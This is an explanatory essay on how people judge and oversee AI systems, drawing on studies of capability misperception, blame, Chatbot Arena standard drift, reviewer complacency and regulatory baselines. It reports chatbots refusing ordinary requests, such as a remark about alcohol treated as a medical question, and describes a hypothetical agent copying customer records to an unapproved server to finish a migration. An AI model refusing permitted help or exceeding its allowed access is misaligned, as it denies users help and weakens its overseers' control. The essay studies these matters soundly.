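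More experience doesn't necessarily correct the mistake. According to *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people overestimate how well AI performs compared with themselves. They also expect an AI's abilities to be closely related, even after seeing evidence that they are not. An overseer who has watched an agent write excellent code may therefore keep expecting its invoices to be just as good, even after seeing it get several wrong.

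People also overestimate how similar an AI's choices are to a human's. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose in a set of decision problems when acting on behalf of a person. The average prediction was much closer to what the participants chose themselves than to GPT-4o's average choice. An overseer who makes this mistake may think that an agent ignored a risk any sensible person would have considered, when the agent weighed the risks differently.

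In Zhang and colleagues' first experiment, participants' trust in a particular self-driving car after an incident correlated strongly with their earlier trust in self-driving cars in general (about 0.6). For human drivers, the correlation was much weaker (between about 0.1 and 0.3). The researchers suggest that people see human drivers as individuals but self-driving cars as all much the same. If so, one widely reported crash could lower people's expectations of every self-driving car, including those made by other companies.

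### Could not or would not

When a system fails at something an overseer thought it could do, either the overseer overestimated it or the system could have succeeded but didn't do what was needed. The second explanation usually leads to more blame. *Actual and counterfactual effort contribute to responsibility attributions in collaborative tasks* (Xiang, Landy and colleagues, 2023) examines this distinction in people who work together. It uses four experiments with 717 participants to compare several explanations of how people assign responsibility. The best one combined how hard each person had tried with whether a different amount of effort would have changed the outcome.

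An invented example shows why the second ingredient matters. Two people try to lift a box that weighs 10, and each makes half their maximum effort.

| | Strength | Effort | Force | Combined force if this person had tried as hard as possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger person | 10 | 50% | 5 | 12 |
| Weaker person | 4 | 50% | 2 | 9 |

Their combined force is 7, so the lift fails. They tried equally hard, so an observer who considered only actual effort would hold them equally responsible. But only the stronger person could have saved the lift by trying harder, so an observer who also considers what more effort would have achieved should hold that person more responsible.

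In this example, the observer knows how strong each person is. The overseer of an AI agent usually has to guess how capable it is. An overseer who thinks the database agent is highly capable may conclude that it didn't bother to check the invoices properly, while one who thinks it has limited ability may decide that it did its best. That would explain how believing a system more capable could make blame harsher, but it is uncertain whether people think about AI this way. Participants in the shared-driving experiment seemed to judge the AI by how long it had driven, not by what else it could have done.

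Even the facts of an incident may not show whether a machine was unable or unwilling to follow an instruction. In 2023, a police officer in Phoenix, Arizona, tried to redirect a driverless Waymo car because a parade was approaching. The car did not follow the instructions, and traffic stopped. Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues write that the car "refused", but add that it may not have been able to recognise the officer's hand signals. "Refused" suggests that the car should have obeyed. If it couldn't read the signals, the fault lies with whoever put it on the road unable to do so.

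The distinction comes up whenever a chatbot declines a request. For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 53 people about refusals in conversations about mental health and interviewed 16 of them. Some users had taken a refusal as the chatbot's personal choice. One felt "kind of betrayed" when a chatbot would not help during an online argument, despite knowing that it was following safety rules. A mental health professional warned that a depressed person might conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me".

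Users preferred refusals that referred to the system's limits over ones that implied the user had done something wrong. One user praised Replika, a companion chatbot, for saying that it was still learning how to talk about a topic. But such wording doesn't always help. When another user mentioned that alcohol affected him more as he got older, a chatbot replied that it was "not able to give medical advice" and told him to see a doctor. He felt that it was no longer on his side, and thought a chatbot should be smart enough to recognize that he hadn't asked for medical advice. A user who thinks a system is this capable may believe it is unwilling to help when it says it is unable to.

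The professionals in the survey rated refusals slightly more favourably than users did, at 4.07 compared with 3.64 on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. The professionals may have been comparing a refusal with the risk of a bad answer, while users compared it with the help they had wanted. The difference is small for a survey of this size, and people seeking emotional support may take a refusal more personally than people whose coding agent declines to delete a file.

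Rerunning the task can sometimes settle whether an AI was able to do it. If the database agent checks the invoices correctly when explicitly asked to, it had the ability all along. But AI agents do not always behave the same way twice. If the agent gets the invoices right in three runs out of ten, whether it "could have" done so depends on how often the overseer thinks an agent must succeed to count as able.

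## Whether standards rise as AI systems improve

People's expectations of an AI system depend partly on other systems they have used, and those systems keep getting better. The four views differ on whether an overseer should therefore be disappointed by work that would have satisfied her a year ago.

### What each view predicts

Suppose overseers judge the database migration again a year later, when the agent hasn't changed but developers have released better ones. The value of the newest agent's ordinary work has risen from 75 to 85 and that of its best work from 90 to 95, while a competent engineer's work is still at 60.

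| What the overseer compares the work with | Verdict on the old migration (worth 70), then a year later | Verdict on the newest agent's ordinary work, then a year later |
|---|---|---|
| What a person would have done | +10, then +10 | +15, then +25 |
| What an agent usually does | −5, then −15 | 0, then 0 |
| The best an agent could have done | −20, then −25 | −15, then −10 |
| Nothing (she judges only what it did) | 70, then 70 | 75, then 85 |

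Overseers would judge the old migration more harshly under both the own-conduct and best-available baselines, but their reactions to new systems would differ. An overseer who compares each agent with what agents usually do never becomes more satisfied, however good agents get. One who compares each agent with the best possible work becomes more satisfied only if ordinary work gets closer to the best, as it does slightly here.

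The verdict of −15 depends on the overseer basing her idea of usual conduct on AI agents in general. If she looked only at the old agent's record, she would still expect 75 and the verdict would stay at −5.

### A million votes on models that never changed

To test these predictions, researchers need people to judge the same unchanged systems over a long period without knowing which system they are judging. Chatbot Arena, a public website, happened to provide this. A visitor types a prompt, reads two models' answers side by side, and votes that one is better, that they tie or that both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

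Chen and colleagues analysed 1,260,967 of these votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024. They kept only votes on pairs of frozen models, which were either dated versions that a company promised not to alter, such as gpt-4-0314, or models whose developers had published a single fixed copy. They compared each pair only with itself at other times, so differences in quality between pairs could not create a trend.

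For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The average share was 17.1%. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. Between those periods, the share rose in all fourteen pairs, and their overall share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

The direction of the trend is more certain than its size. Visitors cast 92% of the votes in 2024, and few pairs stayed on the site for long, so the trend is estimated from many short, overlapping periods. Among the few pairs that people judged over at least six months, the rise was 1.10 points a month, which would still be about 13 points in a year.

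People's choices between the two answers changed much less. When voters picked a winner, they chose the stronger model about two-thirds of the time. This share showed no trend in 2024, while "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points over the same months. In 2023, the stronger model's share fell by as much as nine points during the first few months, but there were few votes then.

Meanwhile, the models on the site improved a great deal. Chen and colleagues estimate that a typical model from August 2024 would score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet across all votes on the site, people chose "both are bad" 19.4% of the time at the start and 20.6% at the end. The own-conduct baseline predicts this for new systems, although people may also have asked better models harder questions.

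### How the bar can rise while the ranking stays the same

Chen and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model. A voter sees some level of quality in each answer and has a bar in mind that an answer must reach to be acceptable. The voter rejects both answers when

the better answer's perceived quality < the bar

and otherwise picks the better one. In this invented example, the same two answers get different votes for two different reasons.

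| | Answer A | Answer B | Bar | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 62 | 55 | 60 | A is better |
| The voter raises the bar | 62 | 55 | 65 | Both are bad |
| The voter reads more closely and notices flaws | 57 | 50 | 60 | Both are bad |

Answer A is seven points ahead in every row, so a voter who had to choose would always pick it. The second and third rows produce the same vote, so the votes can't show whether people raised their standards or read more carefully. Chen and colleagues call voters pickier in either case.

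The stronger model's share of wins can change when voters' standards rise. Suppose 60 of every 100 votes pick a winner, and 40 of those 60 go to the stronger model. If higher standards turn 15 of the 60 into "both are bad", the stronger model keeps its two-thirds share only if it would have won ten of those 15. The steady share in 2024 is therefore an empirical finding, not an automatic result of higher standards. It is also evidence against the idea that voters had stopped paying attention, because careless voting would have pushed the share towards one half.

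### Harder questions, weaker service or a new crowd

The votes could have become harsher even if no one became pickier, for example because people asked harder questions. The organisation that ran the site had a language model label every prompt for difficulty, using the same criteria throughout. With controls for difficulty, language and whether the prompt involved code or maths, the rise was still 1.63 points a month. For easy English prompts with no follow-up questions, it was 1.30.

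These controls are imperfect because the data do not include the text of any prompt or answer. The measured features of the prompts and conversations explained only about 2% of the variation in votes. Chen and colleagues calculated that unmeasured features as closely tied to the trend as the measured ones could explain all of it only if prompts as a whole accounted for about 23% of the variation.

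A company can also change how it runs a fixed model, for instance by giving it new hidden instructions or a tighter length limit. Such changes would often alter how much the model writes. The rise persisted among models whose answers stayed about the same length, though it was smaller, at 1.16 points a month.

The website's developers also edited the voting page 56 times during the period. Counting only the trends between edits, the researchers found a rise of 1.03 points a month. Traffic surged and "both are bad" votes jumped in the last week of the data, but leaving out that week reduced the main estimate only to 1.56 points a month. Some of these checks lower the estimate considerably, so the true drift may be closer to one point a month than two.

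The rise may also reflect a change in who voted, with sceptics replacing early enthusiasts, but individual voters became harsher too. The site identified voters by network address, and 24,508 addresses appeared over at least a month. Within the same address, "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month. When the same address judged the same pair more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points, though this estimate uses fewer than 12,000 votes.

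Newcomers also arrived with higher standards over time. With each later month of arrival, people were 1.25 points more likely to reject the same pair on their first recorded vote. An address is not always one person, and later arrivals may have differed from earlier ones in other ways. But a change in who was voting would not by itself make the same addresses harsher.

### Standards that move slowly

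The strength of the previous pair of models had no reliable effect on a voter's next vote, which suggests that one excellent answer is not enough to make a voter judge ordinary ones more harshly. Chen and colleagues could check this because the site chose which models each voter saw. When they compared each person's votes only with that person's other votes, votes were very slightly milder after a stronger model.

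This result fits adaptation-level theory, which the psychologist Harry Helson set out in a 1964 book. According to the theory, people judge a thing against a reference that combines their past experiences of similar things. As those experiences improve, the reference rises and the same thing seems worse.

In the simplest model, the reference is the average quality of the chatbot answers a voter has read. Suppose a voter has read 40 answers, each with a quality score of 60. One more answer scoring 90 would raise the average only to about 60.7, which would hardly affect the next verdict. If the voter instead read 40 more answers scoring 80 each, the average would rise to 70. The answers need not come from the same website. That would explain why newcomers were already pickier when they arrived, since many had probably used good chatbots elsewhere.

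*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) suggests another mechanism. It found that people widen a category when examples of it become rare. Participants began to see purple dots as blue when blue dots became rare, and neutral faces as threatening when threatening faces became rare. As terrible chatbot answers became less common, voters may similarly have started to count mediocre ones as bad.

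The two mechanisms would produce the same result on Arena because good answers improved while bad ones became rarer. Researchers could tell them apart by showing people increasingly good answers while keeping the number of bad ones constant. If people still became harsher, the rarity of bad answers could not be the reason.

### Which views the drift supports

The drift is hard to explain if voters compared chatbots only with an unchanging person or judged answers only by their content, because either standard should have produced roughly stable verdicts on the same models. Voters may have relied partly on these standards, but something else must have changed.

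The own-conduct baseline can explain the rise in rejections only if voters compared each answer with what chatbots in general usually produce. Voters could not judge a model against its own past answers because its name was hidden, and a frozen model's past answers would have given them no reason to expect more. Rejections rose significantly for 17 of the 18 most frequently judged frozen models, which also suggests that people had one standard for all chatbots.

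The best-available baseline also fits, because someone who has seen a better chatbot may realise that a better answer was possible and mark down an answer that once seemed good enough. If voters always compared answers with the best chatbot they knew, rejections might have jumped whenever a new leading model appeared. The evidence is mixed. Rejections rose by about five points when GPT-4o arrived on Arena in May 2024, but fell by about one point when a new version of GPT-4 Turbo arrived the month before. A model's first day on Arena is also a poor guide to when most people first used it.

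The votes also don't prove that better AI caused the higher standards. The average quality of the models on the site rose in almost a straight line, so anything else that grew steadily over those months would explain the votes just as well. For example, people may have learned where chatbots tend to go wrong, or begun relying on them for work in which errors mattered more.

Chen and colleagues propose an experiment that would settle much of this question. Researchers would give some people a strong AI and others a weak one for the same kinds of task. Everyone would then see the same saved pairs of answers, choose the better answer in each pair, and say whether each answer was acceptable. A later follow-up would show how long any difference between the groups lasted.

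Adding answers with known flaws would help to show whether people who had used the strong AI had raised their standards or were reading more closely. They would be reading more closely if they found more of the flaws, and would have raised their standards if they found the same flaws but accepted fewer answers.

How far the drift applies to professional oversight is also uncertain until someone runs that experiment. Arena's voters were volunteers interested in comparing chatbots, and they judged whether an answer was acceptable, not whether anyone deserved blame. The data end in August 2024, so they cannot show whether people's standards kept pace with the much faster progress since then.

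### Whether people check reliable systems less

Research on automation suggests that better systems may instead face less scrutiny, because a person who has repeatedly watched a system succeed may stop looking closely at its work. Researchers call this complacency when the person monitors the system less than they should and misses failures as a result. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* notes that complacency is more likely with highly reliable systems and occurs in experts as well as novices.

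Checking less is not always a mistake. The benefit of a check is roughly

chance of a mistake × chance that the check catches it × cost of the mistake

Suppose a mistake costs $100 and a check catches half of all mistakes. If an agent makes a mistake in one job out of ten, each check saves $5 on average. If better training reduces that to one job in a hundred, each check saves only $0.50. An engineer whose time costs $2 per check should therefore check the first agent's work but not the second's. However, people also give better agents bigger jobs. If a mistake now costs $1,000, checking the second agent's work saves $5 on average, and an engineer who has lost the habit of checking will check too little.

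People can do worse work with a better system. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a field experiment, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job applications, some of them with an algorithm's recommendations. Recruiters with a higher-quality algorithm were less accurate than those with a lower-quality one, who put in more effort and spent more time on each application.

Recent evidence on coding agents suggests that people notice a failure and then quickly relax. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's code was correct in some tasks, visibly failed the automatic tests in others, and passed them despite a hidden defect in the rest. The researchers warned participants beforehand that the tests covered only basic functions.

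Participants missed the hidden defect in 43 of 71 tasks. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent almost twice as long on tasks where they caught the defect, which suggests they missed the other defects partly because they moved on too soon.

When a hidden defect came right after an open failure, participants caught it in 12 of 24 tasks. When one correct piece of work came in between, they caught it in 1 of 11. The second figure comes from six people. Some defects were also much harder to find than others, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Across all the tasks, having seen an open failure earlier made almost no difference. If a failure does make people more careful, the effect may not last beyond the next task.

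In interviews before the experiment, one regular AI user said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Experienced developers also use shortcuts to avoid reading everything. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), they may trust an agent's plan as an accurate guide to what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passes its tests.

### What experienced users approve

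Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) puts figures on the tendency of experienced Claude Code users to approve fewer steps but interrupt more. New users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions. Among people who had used it for 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions rose with experience from 5% of turns to about 9%. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.)

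Anthropic interprets this as users changing how they oversee the agent as they gain experience, from approving each step beforehand to watching it work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but Claude Code asked for approval by default, so some users may have changed the setting just because they disliked it. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

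The rise in interruptions is weak evidence that experienced users have higher standards, because users can interrupt an agent without criticizing it. The most common reason for interrupting, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical information or a correction. In 7%, users stopped the agent because it had already helped them enough.

Fewer interventions can also mean that fewer are necessary. Between August and December 2025, the average number of interventions per session among Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. To find out whether people are checking too little, researchers need to know how many serious mistakes those people let through.

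Anthropic later measured this with 1,053 paid testers. During each session, one routine permission request changed into a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The company published these results to support replacing manual approval with an automatic check. The testers also had little to lose, because they were not working on their own projects. The decline within a session may have come from boredom or habit rather than growing trust in the agent. Still, it seems unlikely that the testers were examining each command.

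### Why rare mistakes are easy to miss

An overseer may also miss mistakes because they have become rare. Psychologists have studied this in tasks such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 results from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to say they had found one, but their ability to tell targets from harmless items did not reliably change. In some earlier experiments, making targets rarer raised the share that people missed from 10% to 30–40%.

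Professionals showed the effect about as much as novices did. Small studies tended to report larger effects, so the combined estimate may be too high, but the direction was very consistent.

This seems to contradict the finding that people see more blue dots when blue dots become rare. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) investigated the conflict and found that feedback explained much of it. According to Caruso and colleagues, people in such categorisation tasks widened the category when they weren't told whether their answers were right. When they learned the correct answer after each decision, they became more reluctant to use the category, apparently because frequent confirmation that there was nothing to find taught them to expect nothing. In visual searches without feedback, the reluctance was weaker, but people did not reliably start seeing extra targets.

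Arena voters never learned whether their verdict was correct, so their idea of a bad answer could have widened. A programmer who approves an agent's work and then watches it run gets closer to constant feedback, most of it reassuring. The same improvement in AI could therefore make the voter harsher and the programmer less likely to report a problem. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by varying feedback while people oversee an improving AI.

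### When ratings rise instead

Ratings can also become more generous over time. In *Reputation Inflation* (2019), Filippas, Horton and Golden studied a large online marketplace where employers rate the freelancers they hire. The share of these ratings that were a full five stars rose from 33% to 85% in six years.

Some of this rise came from better work or happier employers. To estimate how much, the researchers used early reviews to learn which written comments went with which scores, then predicted later scores from later comments. The predicted scores rose much less than the real ones. They attributed more than half of the increase to employers lowering their standards for a good score.

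The marketplace also collected private ratings that workers could not see. For ten months, these fell while public ratings of the same jobs rose. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire a worker again, 28.4% still gave that worker at least four stars in public. When the marketplace began showing other employers summaries of the private ratings, those ratings started to rise too.

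Filippas and colleagues' explanation is that employers avoided giving bad ratings because they did not want to hurt a worker's prospects or deal with complaints. As high scores became normal, a middling score did more damage, so employers became even less willing to give one. The scores therefore reflected what employers were prepared to report, which can differ from what they thought of the work.

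Arena's voters had no such reason to be lenient, because they lost nothing by rejecting two anonymous chatbots. Oversight inside a company may be more like the marketplace, because a reviewer who rejects an agent's work may have to redo it, miss a deadline or argue with the colleague who set up the agent. Official approval rates could then stay high or rise while reviewers privately become less satisfied.

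### How stricter verdicts and fewer checks can go together

An overseer decides whether to examine a piece of work before she decides whether it is good enough. A reliable agent can give her less reason to look and a higher standard for the work she does examine. The share of all jobs she rejects equals the share she examines multiplied by the share of examined jobs she rejects. The numbers below are invented.

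| | Jobs she examines | Examined jobs she rejects | All jobs she rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 80% | 15% | 12% |
| Second year | 30% | 25% | 7.5% |

If the agent's work stayed the same and she chose at random which jobs to examine, she would have become stricter about the work she read. But her company would see rejections fall by more than a third, and might conclude that the agent had improved or that she had become more lenient.

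Claude Code's users may be a real example. They approve nearly every request to run an individual command but reject 39% of the agent's plans. They may treat the requests as interruptions and the plans as work to judge. They may also reject plans only because they have changed their minds, so the difference does not prove that they have high standards.

Overseers are probably most likely to judge an agent more strictly while checking it less when it usually succeeds, its mistakes are hard to see, and they can approve its work without reading it. This combination is less likely when the work is already in front of the overseer, as it was for Arena's voters, or when a failed test reveals the mistake. An overseer who compares the agent with an engineer whose work has not improved may check less without becoming stricter.

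An AI's past successes can lead an overseer to check its work less carefully and also to judge a serious failure by a higher standard. A head of engineering might approve a migration in seconds because the last 50 went well. If customers then lose access, she learns of the problem without having to look for it, and she compares the migration she barely read with the 50 that succeeded.

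## Whether the baseline can be set in advance, and which one to set

One overseer may compare a migration with the last 50 while a colleague uses a different baseline. Their company could avoid this by choosing a baseline beforehand and telling both to use it. That works only if people can follow such an instruction and the baseline suits the decision the company has to make.

### Getting raters to follow a rule

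In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Stephane Hatgis-Kessell and three colleagues tried to change how people choose between clips from the delivery game. They wanted some participants to choose by total reward and others by regret, meaning how far the van's driving fell short of the best possible. They did not steer the control groups toward either measure.

The researchers began by displaying the relevant number. Of 124 participants, some saw each van's score beside the clip, some saw how much money the van had lost by not taking the best route, and the rest saw only the clips. Nobody told the participants to use the numbers.

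Next, the researchers trained groups of ten people to calculate the relevant number. Participants practised on 18 pairs of clips and received feedback on 12. In a follow-up experiment, new groups received the same training and then judged a spaceship game with different rewards.

Finally, the researchers changed only the question, with nine people in each group. They asked the control group "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage choosing by total reward, they asked another group "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" To encourage choosing by regret, they asked a third group "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

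The table gives the share of choices that matched the intended rule.

| What the researchers did | Intended rule | Control group | Influenced group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the number | Total reward | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Displayed the number | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Trained people | Total reward | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Trained people | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Trained people, then switched games | Total reward | 60.0% | 86.3% |
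| Trained people, then switched games | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Changed the question | Total reward | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Changed the question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Displaying the number worked well for both rules, total reward and regret, but a developer who could calculate it would already know what people value and wouldn't need to ask them. Training is more practical, and it also worked for both rules in the original game. However, trained participants answered a question that named the number they had learned to calculate, so training may not account for the whole effect. Changing the question alone had a modest effect for total reward and no reliable effect for regret, where there was less room for improvement because people already tended to choose by regret.

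The most discouraging result for having overseers use the best-available baseline came from the switch to the spaceship game. Participants trained to choose by regret agreed with their rule more than those trained to choose by total reward did with theirs (6.6 against 4.8 on a seven-point scale). But they rated themselves worse at applying it (4.6 against 6.0) and found it harder to stay focused. Similarly, a reviewer may accept that an agent should do the best it can but be unable to work out what that is on an unfamiliar job.

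A question can also have an unintended effect. In a version of the game where tunnels sent the van to a random place, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people think about where the van ended up. The question didn't reliably do that, but it moved their choices towards regret, which the question written for regret failed to do. A company should therefore test a new review form on a few cases before relying on it.

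These experiments were small, and the researchers discarded the answers of 19 of the 49 people in the main training experiment and 33 of the 60 in the first question experiment, because those people had misunderstood the game or weren't paying attention. Professional reviewers would presumably understand their own field better than these participants understood the game, but their work is also much harder than judging a van on a grid.

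Another, less obvious limit is that participants never had to compare the van with a perfect driver themselves. In the training and question experiments, both clips in a pair began from the same place, so participants could ignore the best possible result. The researchers taught the regret groups to add what the van had earned to the most it could still earn, which leads to the same choices as comparing it with a perfect driver. When the researchers displayed regret, most pairs began from different places, so the best possible result did matter, but the computer made the comparison.

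Showing overseers the alternative may therefore be better than asking them to imagine it. A reviewer of the database migration could see an engineer's work on a similar database as a human baseline, or the agent's last ten jobs as an own-conduct baseline. None of these experiments tested either approach, but people change whom they blame when a lawyer suggests an alternative, so a concrete example would probably influence them.

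A developer can use more than one rule. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting separate sets of choices under different rules, because total reward shows which results are good and regret shows which decisions are good. A review form could likewise include separate questions about how the migration turned out and whether the agent chose a sensible method.

### Correcting for a standard that has moved

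Overseers who start with the same baseline may not keep it. Chatbot Arena's voters became more likely to reject the same models' answers over the months, although nobody had told them to raise their standards. Chen and colleagues tested a way to measure and remove this change.

They applied it to 18 frozen models, each with at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. For each model, the correction had three steps:

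1. Set aside every pair that included the model, and keep all the other pairs of frozen models.
2. Estimate how much "both are bad" votes rose on those other pairs by each month, comparing every pair only with itself.
3. Subtract that month's rise from the votes on the model's own pairs.

If a model's rejections rose only because voters had become stricter in general, little of the rise should remain after correcting for that. The correction reduced the average rise from 1.40 percentage points a month to 0.19. Three models still had a reliable upward trend, and one had a reliable downward trend.

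The model's own pairs are set aside so that they don't affect the correction. If they were included and the model really had become worse, the calculation would count part of its decline as a change in voters' standards and subtract it.

In an invented example, rejections on a set of reference pairs rise by five points between January and June, and a provider wants to know whether two of its models have become worse.

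| | Rejected in January | Rejected in June | Rise | Rise after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model that never changed | 15% | 21% | 6 points | 1 point |
| A model the provider updated | 15% | 28% | 13 points | 8 points |

In the uncorrected figures, both models seem to have become worse. After the correction, the first looks almost unchanged, but the second still looks eight points worse. This gives the provider good reason to examine the second model's update, but it doesn't prove that the update caused harm, because users may also have started giving that model harder work.

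Chen and colleagues tested the correction only on models that had not changed. Their result shows that the correction removes most false alarms, but it doesn't show how reliably the correction would detect a real decline. The frozen models answered new prompts each month. Chen and colleagues point out that saved prompts and answers would be a stricter reference, since only the reader would change.

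The correction also assumes that standards change about equally for everything. If users become stricter about code but not about emails, a correction based on a single reference set will be too small for code and too large for emails. A reference set also can't measure further increases in strictness once reviewers reject every answer in it, because the rejection rate can't rise any higher.

A company could use the same method by mixing a few of last year's migrations, without their dates, into each month's reviews. If reviewers accepted eight out of ten last year and accept only six of the same ten now, they have become stricter. Ordinary migrations would work better than famous failures, which reviewers might recognise.

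Arena voters who chose "both are bad" also couldn't record which answer was better. Chen and colleagues recommend always asking which answer is better and whether each one is acceptable. A company could, for example, ask reviewers both questions twice, a year apart, about the same saved work by an old agent and a new one.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers prefer the new agent's work | 70% | 70% |
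| The new agent's work is acceptable | 80% | 65% |
| The old agent's work is acceptable | 60% | 45% |

The company needs both questions to see that reviewers still rank the agents in the same order but now want more than either agent provided. The acceptability question alone would show the new agent's approval falling by 15 points, and the forced choice alone would show no change.

### The careful and competent driver

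A written baseline can prevent some disagreements that training and correction can't, because it states what everyone should compare the AI with. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets two baselines for the safety principles that the transport secretary must write. The principles must aim to ensure that self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", which is a human baseline. They must also aim to ensure that the vehicles make Britain's roads safer than they would be without them, which is an absence baseline.

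A vehicle can meet one aim and miss the other. Suppose that over some distance, average drivers have ten crashes, careful and competent drivers have six, and a self-driving car has eight. Replacing average drivers with this car would prevent a fifth of their crashes, but the car would still be less safe than a careful and competent driver. A car with five crashes would be safer than a careful and competent driver, but if it was so convenient that people travelled more than twice as far, total crashes would rise.

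The government published draft principles on 17 June in a consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026). The Act allows a standard "equivalent to, or higher than" that of careful and competent drivers, and the draft sets "equivalent to" as the minimum. That minimum is stricter than the standard of the average driver.

Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought this standard too low for machines with such good sensors and reactions. The government gives three main reasons for not setting a higher one. Nobody has defined or measured a standard above careful and competent driving. A planned United Nations regulation uses a similar standard, and extra national requirements could slow approval. Delay would postpone whatever safety benefits the cars bring.

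According to *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, the phrase is already the legal benchmark for assessing human driving. But participants in six public workshops often found it ambiguous, and they supported it more once they understood that it meant better than average. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete version for automated lane-keeping systems, which would compare them with an imagined driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

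The British draft makes the comparison more specific by listing behaviours instead of setting a target such as "half as many crashes". The government argues that there will be too few self-driving cars on British roads at first to test a numerical target, and that crash statistics arrive too late to help decide whether to approve a vehicle. When regulators use data on human drivers, the draft says the data should come from comparable places and from drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding.

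One of the draft's ten principles is that vehicles should "predict, detect, and respond to hazards proactively". In the dispute over the driverless taxi that hit a child in Santa Monica, a duty to predict hazards supports comparing the taxi with Koopman's cautious driver rather than Waymo's attentive one. However, the draft doesn't specify when the comparison should begin.

The consultation on the principles closed on 9 September 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), and both Houses of Parliament must approve the final version before it takes effect. The principles are mainly meant to help the transport secretary decide whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. *Automated vehicles* adds that regulators might also use them when deciding whether to investigate an incident or punish a company.

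### Professionals, and the option of failing

The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, also uses a human baseline, but to judge finished work rather than conduct. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. At launch, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that its Claude Fable 5.2 model had reached 41.3%.

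Because the human work for each project already exists, evaluators don't have to imagine what a professional would have produced. The baseline also stays the same as agents improve, so the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% is easy to interpret. But the score counts only successes, so an agent that narrowly misses the professional's standard gets the same result as one that delivers nothing useful. A client in 2026 may also be choosing between an agent and a freelancer who uses one, and that freelancer could do better than the professional in the index.

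Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, uses an imagined professional as the baseline. Under the version published in January 2026, Claude should consider what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in its position, then adjust for the ways it differs from a person. For example, Claude may be unable to pause and consult a colleague, as a human professional often can. Copies of the same model are also likely to make the same mistake, whereas different people may not.

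This is a higher standard than ordinary competence. In the database example, it is closer to the engineer who schedules the move for the night (80) than to the competent one (60). The adjustments could raise or lower the standard. An agent that can't ask a colleague about the invoices has a better excuse for getting them wrong. But if thousands of copies are moving databases, each has more reason to stop when it is unsure. Two overseers could accept the same test and still disagree about how much to adjust it.

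Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, relies less on an imagined person. THE Journal reported that the draft puts human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

Such a rule changes which alternatives count. Suppose the database agent can finish the move only by copying customer records to an unapproved server. The result would be worth 70 and leaving the database alone would be worth 40, so an overseer who compared only those values would give the workaround +30. Under the draft code, the workaround is unacceptable, and the agent should stop and accept the 40. An overseer who knows this should not criticise the agent for leaving the move unfinished.

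A rule like this is easier to apply consistently than a comparison with a professional, as long as the rule is clear. But it doesn't help in choosing between two permitted methods when one is much better. An overseer would still need a baseline for most ordinary work.

### Whether the standard should stay still

The strongest reason for a fixed standard is that it makes verdicts from different years comparable. A company can see whether its agents are improving, and a developer knows what it has to achieve. Writing the standard down before a case's outcome is known also prevents people from choosing one afterwards to get the verdict they want.

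A fixed standard can become too easy, however. A benchmark on which every agent scores 100% can't show which agent is better. People's needs also change. Someone who used a chatbot to write party invitations may now use it to check contracts, where an error could cost money. If people have good reasons to expect more, adjusting the ratings to remove the effect of their higher expectations would make them look more satisfied than they are. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting one measure with a fixed standard and another with a current standard.

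A moving standard also has the advantage of reflecting what has become possible. If most self-driving cars can avoid a certain kind of crash at little cost, "a careful human driver would have crashed too" is a weak excuse for one that can't. Holding that car to the human standard would leave people exposed to a danger that engineers know how to remove.

But a standard based on what agents usually do will fall if every new agent becomes careless about invoices. In the online marketplace where five-star ratings became normal, employers lowered the standard for a good public score without anyone deciding to. A standard tied to the best system on the market can instead rise too fast. One company's breakthrough could make every other product unacceptable overnight, including products still much safer than the people they replace.

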